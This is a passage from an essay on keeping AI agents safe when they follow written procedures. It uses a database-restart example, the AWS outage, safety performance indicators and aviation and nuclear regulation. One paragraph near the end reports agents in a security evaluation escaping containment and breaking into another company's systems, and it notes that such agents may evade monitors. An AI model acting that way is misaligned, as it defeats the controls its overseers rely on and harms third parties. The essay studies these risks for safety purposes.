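At 11:48 pm Pacific time, the deletion removed every numerical address behind DynamoDB's main name in the region. It also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers had restored the addresses by hand by 2:25 am, but the effects on other services lasted until the afternoon.

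Both Enactors carried out their steps as written. Those steps relied on the assumption that a plan would be applied quickly, and the clean-up relied on the assumption that a very old plan could not be in use. AWS fairly calls the fault a latent software defect, but if a program can count as an operator, this is also close to a clear example of an accident that happened while a procedure was followed correctly.

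Checking later would have left less time for something to change between the check and the action, but still some. To eliminate that time, engineers have to make the check part of the action. In the shop's case, a restarted server would have to claim the role of main database before accepting orders, and the claim would fail while another server held that role. At 120 seconds, A would restart, fail to claim the role and stay out of use, and the shop would keep running on B.

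However, no server can claim the role if the record of who holds it is unavailable. AWS had a similar problem that night. Another of its systems holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. As the leases ran out, customers' existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on servers without a lease.

### Measuring how often assumptions fail

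A check before each restart protects one shop on one night. The company also has to look at many restarts together to see whether an assumption has started to fail more often.

It can begin by stating the agent's operational design domain. For example, the agent might handle only single failures that occur outside planned maintenance, on software versions that the engineers have tested. The agent can easily detect an untested version and stop. Other departures from the domain are harder to detect in any one case, such as when new software starts switching databases by itself.

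UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, has a method for catching failed assumptions. A company must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in given surroundings. It must then keep testing that argument with safety performance indicators.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement that a company compares with a threshold and ties to a claim in its safety case. A camera's 1% miss rate is not an indicator by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the car's other sensors and where it drives. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its safety case.

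An indicator also differs from an alarm that stops the car. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind in every 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within that limit, and only the record of the whole fleet can show whether there have been too many.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as the number of times a fail-safe activates unexpectedly, can warn of a problem before it causes harm. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that UL 4600 does not let companies rely on lagging indicators alone.

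The shop example shows why. Suppose the agent's supplier uses it for many shops and it makes 400 restarts a month. According to the safety case, fewer than one restart in 10,000 will leave two databases accepting orders. At exactly that rate, the supplier would see one such event every 25 months on average, so counting them would reveal very little. But it can also count restarts in which server A fails to take the main role because B already has it. If that has never happened before, then happens six times in the month after a team installs the automatic switch, the runbook's assumption is clearly no longer true, even though nobody has lost an order yet.

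Ratiu and colleagues also list ways indicators can fail. A claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, a large safety case has too many claims to measure them all, and a warning can come too late. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by counting losses that happened without an earlier warning from the lower-level indicators. If the supplier found split orders but no failed claims, it would know it was measuring the wrong thing.

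All this requires people to collect the data and investigate each violation. They can then use the results to update the estimate of risk, as *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes for aircraft that taxi autonomously. In the earlier formula, this would mean updating *q*, the chance that an assumption is false.

### Choosing a fallback to fit the state

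The agent also needs an action to take when an assumption fails. Stopping and asking for help is often sensible, but Waymo's cars blocked streets by doing this. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe how robotaxis in San Francisco stopped to avoid the risk of a crash and got in the way of emergency vehicles. The shop's engineers could instead list the states the agent can tell apart and choose an action for each.

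| State | Action |
|---|---|
| A is down and B has not taken over | Restart A |
| A is down and B has taken over | Leave A off and tell an engineer |
| Both are accepting orders | Stop A accepting orders, keep its data and call an engineer |
| The record of the main server is unavailable | Wait two minutes, then call an engineer |
| Three or more databases are down | Pause all restarts and call an engineer |

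The safeguard in the last row protects against a common-cause failure. During the AWS outage, automatic health checks kept failing on load balancers, which share out traffic among servers, because new machines had joined before their network connections were ready. The checks took healthy equipment out of service, and engineers eventually switched off the automatic removal. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in this way. A limit will sometimes block the right action. If three databases crash for unrelated reasons, the shop's agent will leave all three down while it waits for an engineer.

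It is also easy to leave out a state. AWS's customer support site had a fallback in case the system that supplied account details stopped responding. That night the system responded with invalid information instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The shop's agent would have a similar problem if the record named the wrong server.

Every extra state adds another branch to test, and engineers seldom see the rare branches in use. After DynamoDB recovered, AWS's lease system had so many leases to renew that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before one worked. The company has since promised to test that recovery regularly.

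### Deciding who may stop and who may depart

An organisation should decide in advance who may stop a procedure and who may depart from it. In the shop, the agent could be free to stop at any point before the restart. It should need a person's approval to wipe A and rebuild it from B's copy, because that step is not in the runbook and could destroy the only record of some orders.

Developers can enforce human approval in software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that the program that runs an agent can include approval checkpoints. The agent then cannot take certain actions until a person approves them, however it interprets its instructions.

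The accident at Überlingen, where a controller and a collision warning system gave one crew opposite instructions, shows why people deploying AI also need to decide which instructions take priority. For the shop, a simple rule would be that anyone's order to stop takes effect immediately, while an order to restart a server despite a failed check needs a second engineer's approval.

Requiring approval causes problems besides delay. An engineer who has approved 399 harmless restarts may approve the next without looking. Her review also adds little if her screen shows only what the agent has already seen. Too many requests can overwhelm the people answering them, as in San Francisco. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

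On the night of the crash, the agent finds that B has taken over, leaves A off and tells the engineer on call. Customers can still place orders, so she waits until morning and then sets A up as a copy of B.

### Getting reports back into the instructions

By then the shop is running normally, and the runbook could easily be left unchanged. In tests by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents seldom reported an outdated path on their own, but they did report conflicts when instructed to list them. The shop can therefore require a report whenever a check stops a restart.

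The database team can then rewrite the step so that the agent sets A up as a copy of B if B has taken over. The team should also look for the same assumption in other runbooks, and test the new version by crashing A on purpose and letting B take over. Because every instance of the agent will use the new runbook, the team should try it on a few databases first.

The reason for the change should travel with it, unlike the de-icing procedure that reached Comair's FAA inspector without its explanation.

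Letting the agent edit the runbook would be quicker than human review, but the agent could then turn one misleading experience into a rule for every shop. Human review can also introduce mistakes, as when staff at Salem put old water levels back into a revised procedure. Under UL 4600, a company that updates its software must consider whether its safety indicators need updating too.

People need to be willing to report problems too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends anonymous, no-fault reporting for AI companies, modelled on the US system for aviation. This matters even when an agent does the work, because the engineers who wrote its runbook have careers to protect.

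### What aviation and nuclear regulators ask of AI

Aviation regulators have started to ask for several of these safeguards, mostly in draft rules. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply these general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

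In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations would have to define an operational domain for each AI system, use data that represents that domain, set measurable performance indicators, and detect deviations in service. Certified systems could not keep learning during operation. Developers would instead train new versions offline and introduce them through a documented process. This would prevent a system from drifting away from the version the regulator approved, although its surroundings could still change.

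EASA (2026) gave a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators a list of questions that authorities could ask applicants. They could ask what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The question about the human role would have been worth asking about the 737 MAX, because Boeing expected pilots to deal quickly with a fault it had never simulated in full.

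EASA also suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is reasonable, but it depends on the verification being independent, and a second language model may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

In June 2026 EASA extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present, where no crew would notice that something was wrong. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people should remain the only decision-makers. It warned that an AI system at the edge of its operational domain might give a made-up answer without alerting the user.

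*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. Developers therefore still have to work out how to comply.

The American regulators have so far relied more on general principles. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning, and favours introducing AI gradually. The same year, the NRC published joint principles with the British and Canadian nuclear regulators as non-binding advice.

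### How far the lessons carry over

Comparing a database to a reactor can be useful even though running one is very different from running the other. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, many of them about weapons. She found that a comparison can help even where the fields differ, for example by showing why a policy that worked in one would fail in the other.

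The biggest difficulty is that nobody can list every assumption. The shop's table lists five, but it could have listed fifty. Kroll, Smart and colleagues note in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that designers often assume a smaller range of behaviour than the real system is capable of.

A partial answer is to monitor the result as well as the assumptions behind it. A program that checks every few seconds whether exactly one server is accepting orders would catch the split even if no one had thought of its cause. Symptom-based procedures help reactor operators in the same way. The engineers still have to know which results matter, and the check finds the problem only after it has begun.

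Engineers may ignore even a good alarm. Suppose B unexpectedly takes over in one restart out of 1,000, and the check always detects this but also gives a false warning in 2% of the other restarts. In 1,000 restarts, the engineers will get one real warning and about 20 false ones. They may come to distrust all the warnings, much as the operators at Three Mile Island came to distrust high temperature readings.

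The shop can reduce the problem by having the agent handle most warnings itself with a safe fallback, and call an engineer only when no safe fallback exists. A stricter threshold would also reduce false warnings, but it might miss a real one.

AI agents also differ from trained crews. Reid and colleagues write that language models tend to invent answers, lose track of long tasks and misstate how confident they are. Small changes in the wording of an instruction can change what they do. Checking the record is therefore much more reliable than asking an agent whether it is sure that B has not taken over. Many copies of an agent can also make the same mistake at once, which is less likely with two airline crews because they have different experiences.

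Some of the differences favour the agents. Engineers can run an agent through the same simulated failure a thousand times, with small variations, which would be too expensive with pilots. A company can also correct an instruction for every copy in minutes, while the rules on de-icing boots took years to change. Software checks also avoid the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people.

The safeguards work best inside one organisation. Reid and colleagues point out that a company has less control when its agents deal with other companies' systems, and even less on the open internet. If another firm runs the shop's database, the shop may have no way to make that firm take responsibility for an assumption or announce a change.

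Some AI incidents have a different cause. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation escaped their containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents went beyond what they were meant to do, so the problem was not an outdated procedure. The operators assumed that the containment would hold, and monitoring that assumption would help, but agents that work around one control may work around the monitor too. Preventing such incidents takes security measures and better-behaved models, and accidents in which people followed the rules offer little guidance on either.

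### What past disasters suggest for AI companies

In her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation departs from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes normal. Barkett and colleagues argue that commercial pressure, false confidence from earlier successes, poor communication and weak outside oversight put AI companies at risk of the same process.

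One of their examples is Three Mile Island. In their account, operators handled years of small anomalies at the plant with informal workarounds, which eventually became standard practice. The resulting gap between the written procedures and the actual work left the operators unable to understand the accident.

The staff of the President's Commission criticized the procedures themselves, two of which supported the operators' decision to cut back the cooling water. Following the procedures more closely would not have kept the water on.

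The operators' habit of discounting signs of a leaking valve fits Barkett and colleagues' account well, but the most damaging action, cutting back the injection, fits the staff's findings better.

The two readings lead to different advice for the shop. If workarounds are the main danger, the shop should compare the agent's logs with the runbook and investigate every departure. This audit would have found nothing wrong on the night of the crash, because the agent followed each step as written. If the procedure is the main danger, the shop should test the runbook on the current system and look for steps that do harm when the agent follows them. This test would have exposed the automatic switch to B, but it would miss an engineer who routinely silenced alarms.

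The shop probably needs both, though testing the runbook seems more urgent for agents that follow instructions as closely as those in the experiments did. Barkett and colleagues warn that adding rules will not be enough. They suggest that, before a system goes into use, its developers imagine that it has failed and work out which decisions could have led to the failure, an exercise that suits either problem. They also recommend that the authority to halt a deployment be independent of the people under pressure to release the system.

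Their evidence that AI companies are already drifting is limited, as they acknowledge. A company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They propose comparing successive versions of the policy to see whether the changes follow new safety findings or competitors' actions. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so we cannot tell from these cases how often such drift leads to disaster.

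Kroll and colleagues focus more on accidents in which every component works as intended. One of their examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Because Black patients spent less on care than others with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs, and more accurate cost predictions would not have helped.

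They also warn that organisations can carry out safety activities for their own sake. A team could fill in a table of assumptions to pass a review and never check again for signs that the assumptions have failed. They recommend senior safety roles, careful review of near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who persistently look for faults.

According to Kroll and colleagues, people usually knew about the risks before a disaster but did not act. This fits Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where engineers had already identified the danger. But it is much easier to pick out the right warning afterwards, and people can take a warning seriously and still reach the wrong conclusion. Boeing's safety board studied the 737's autothrottle fault years before the Amsterdam crash and concluded that pilots would have enough warning to step in.
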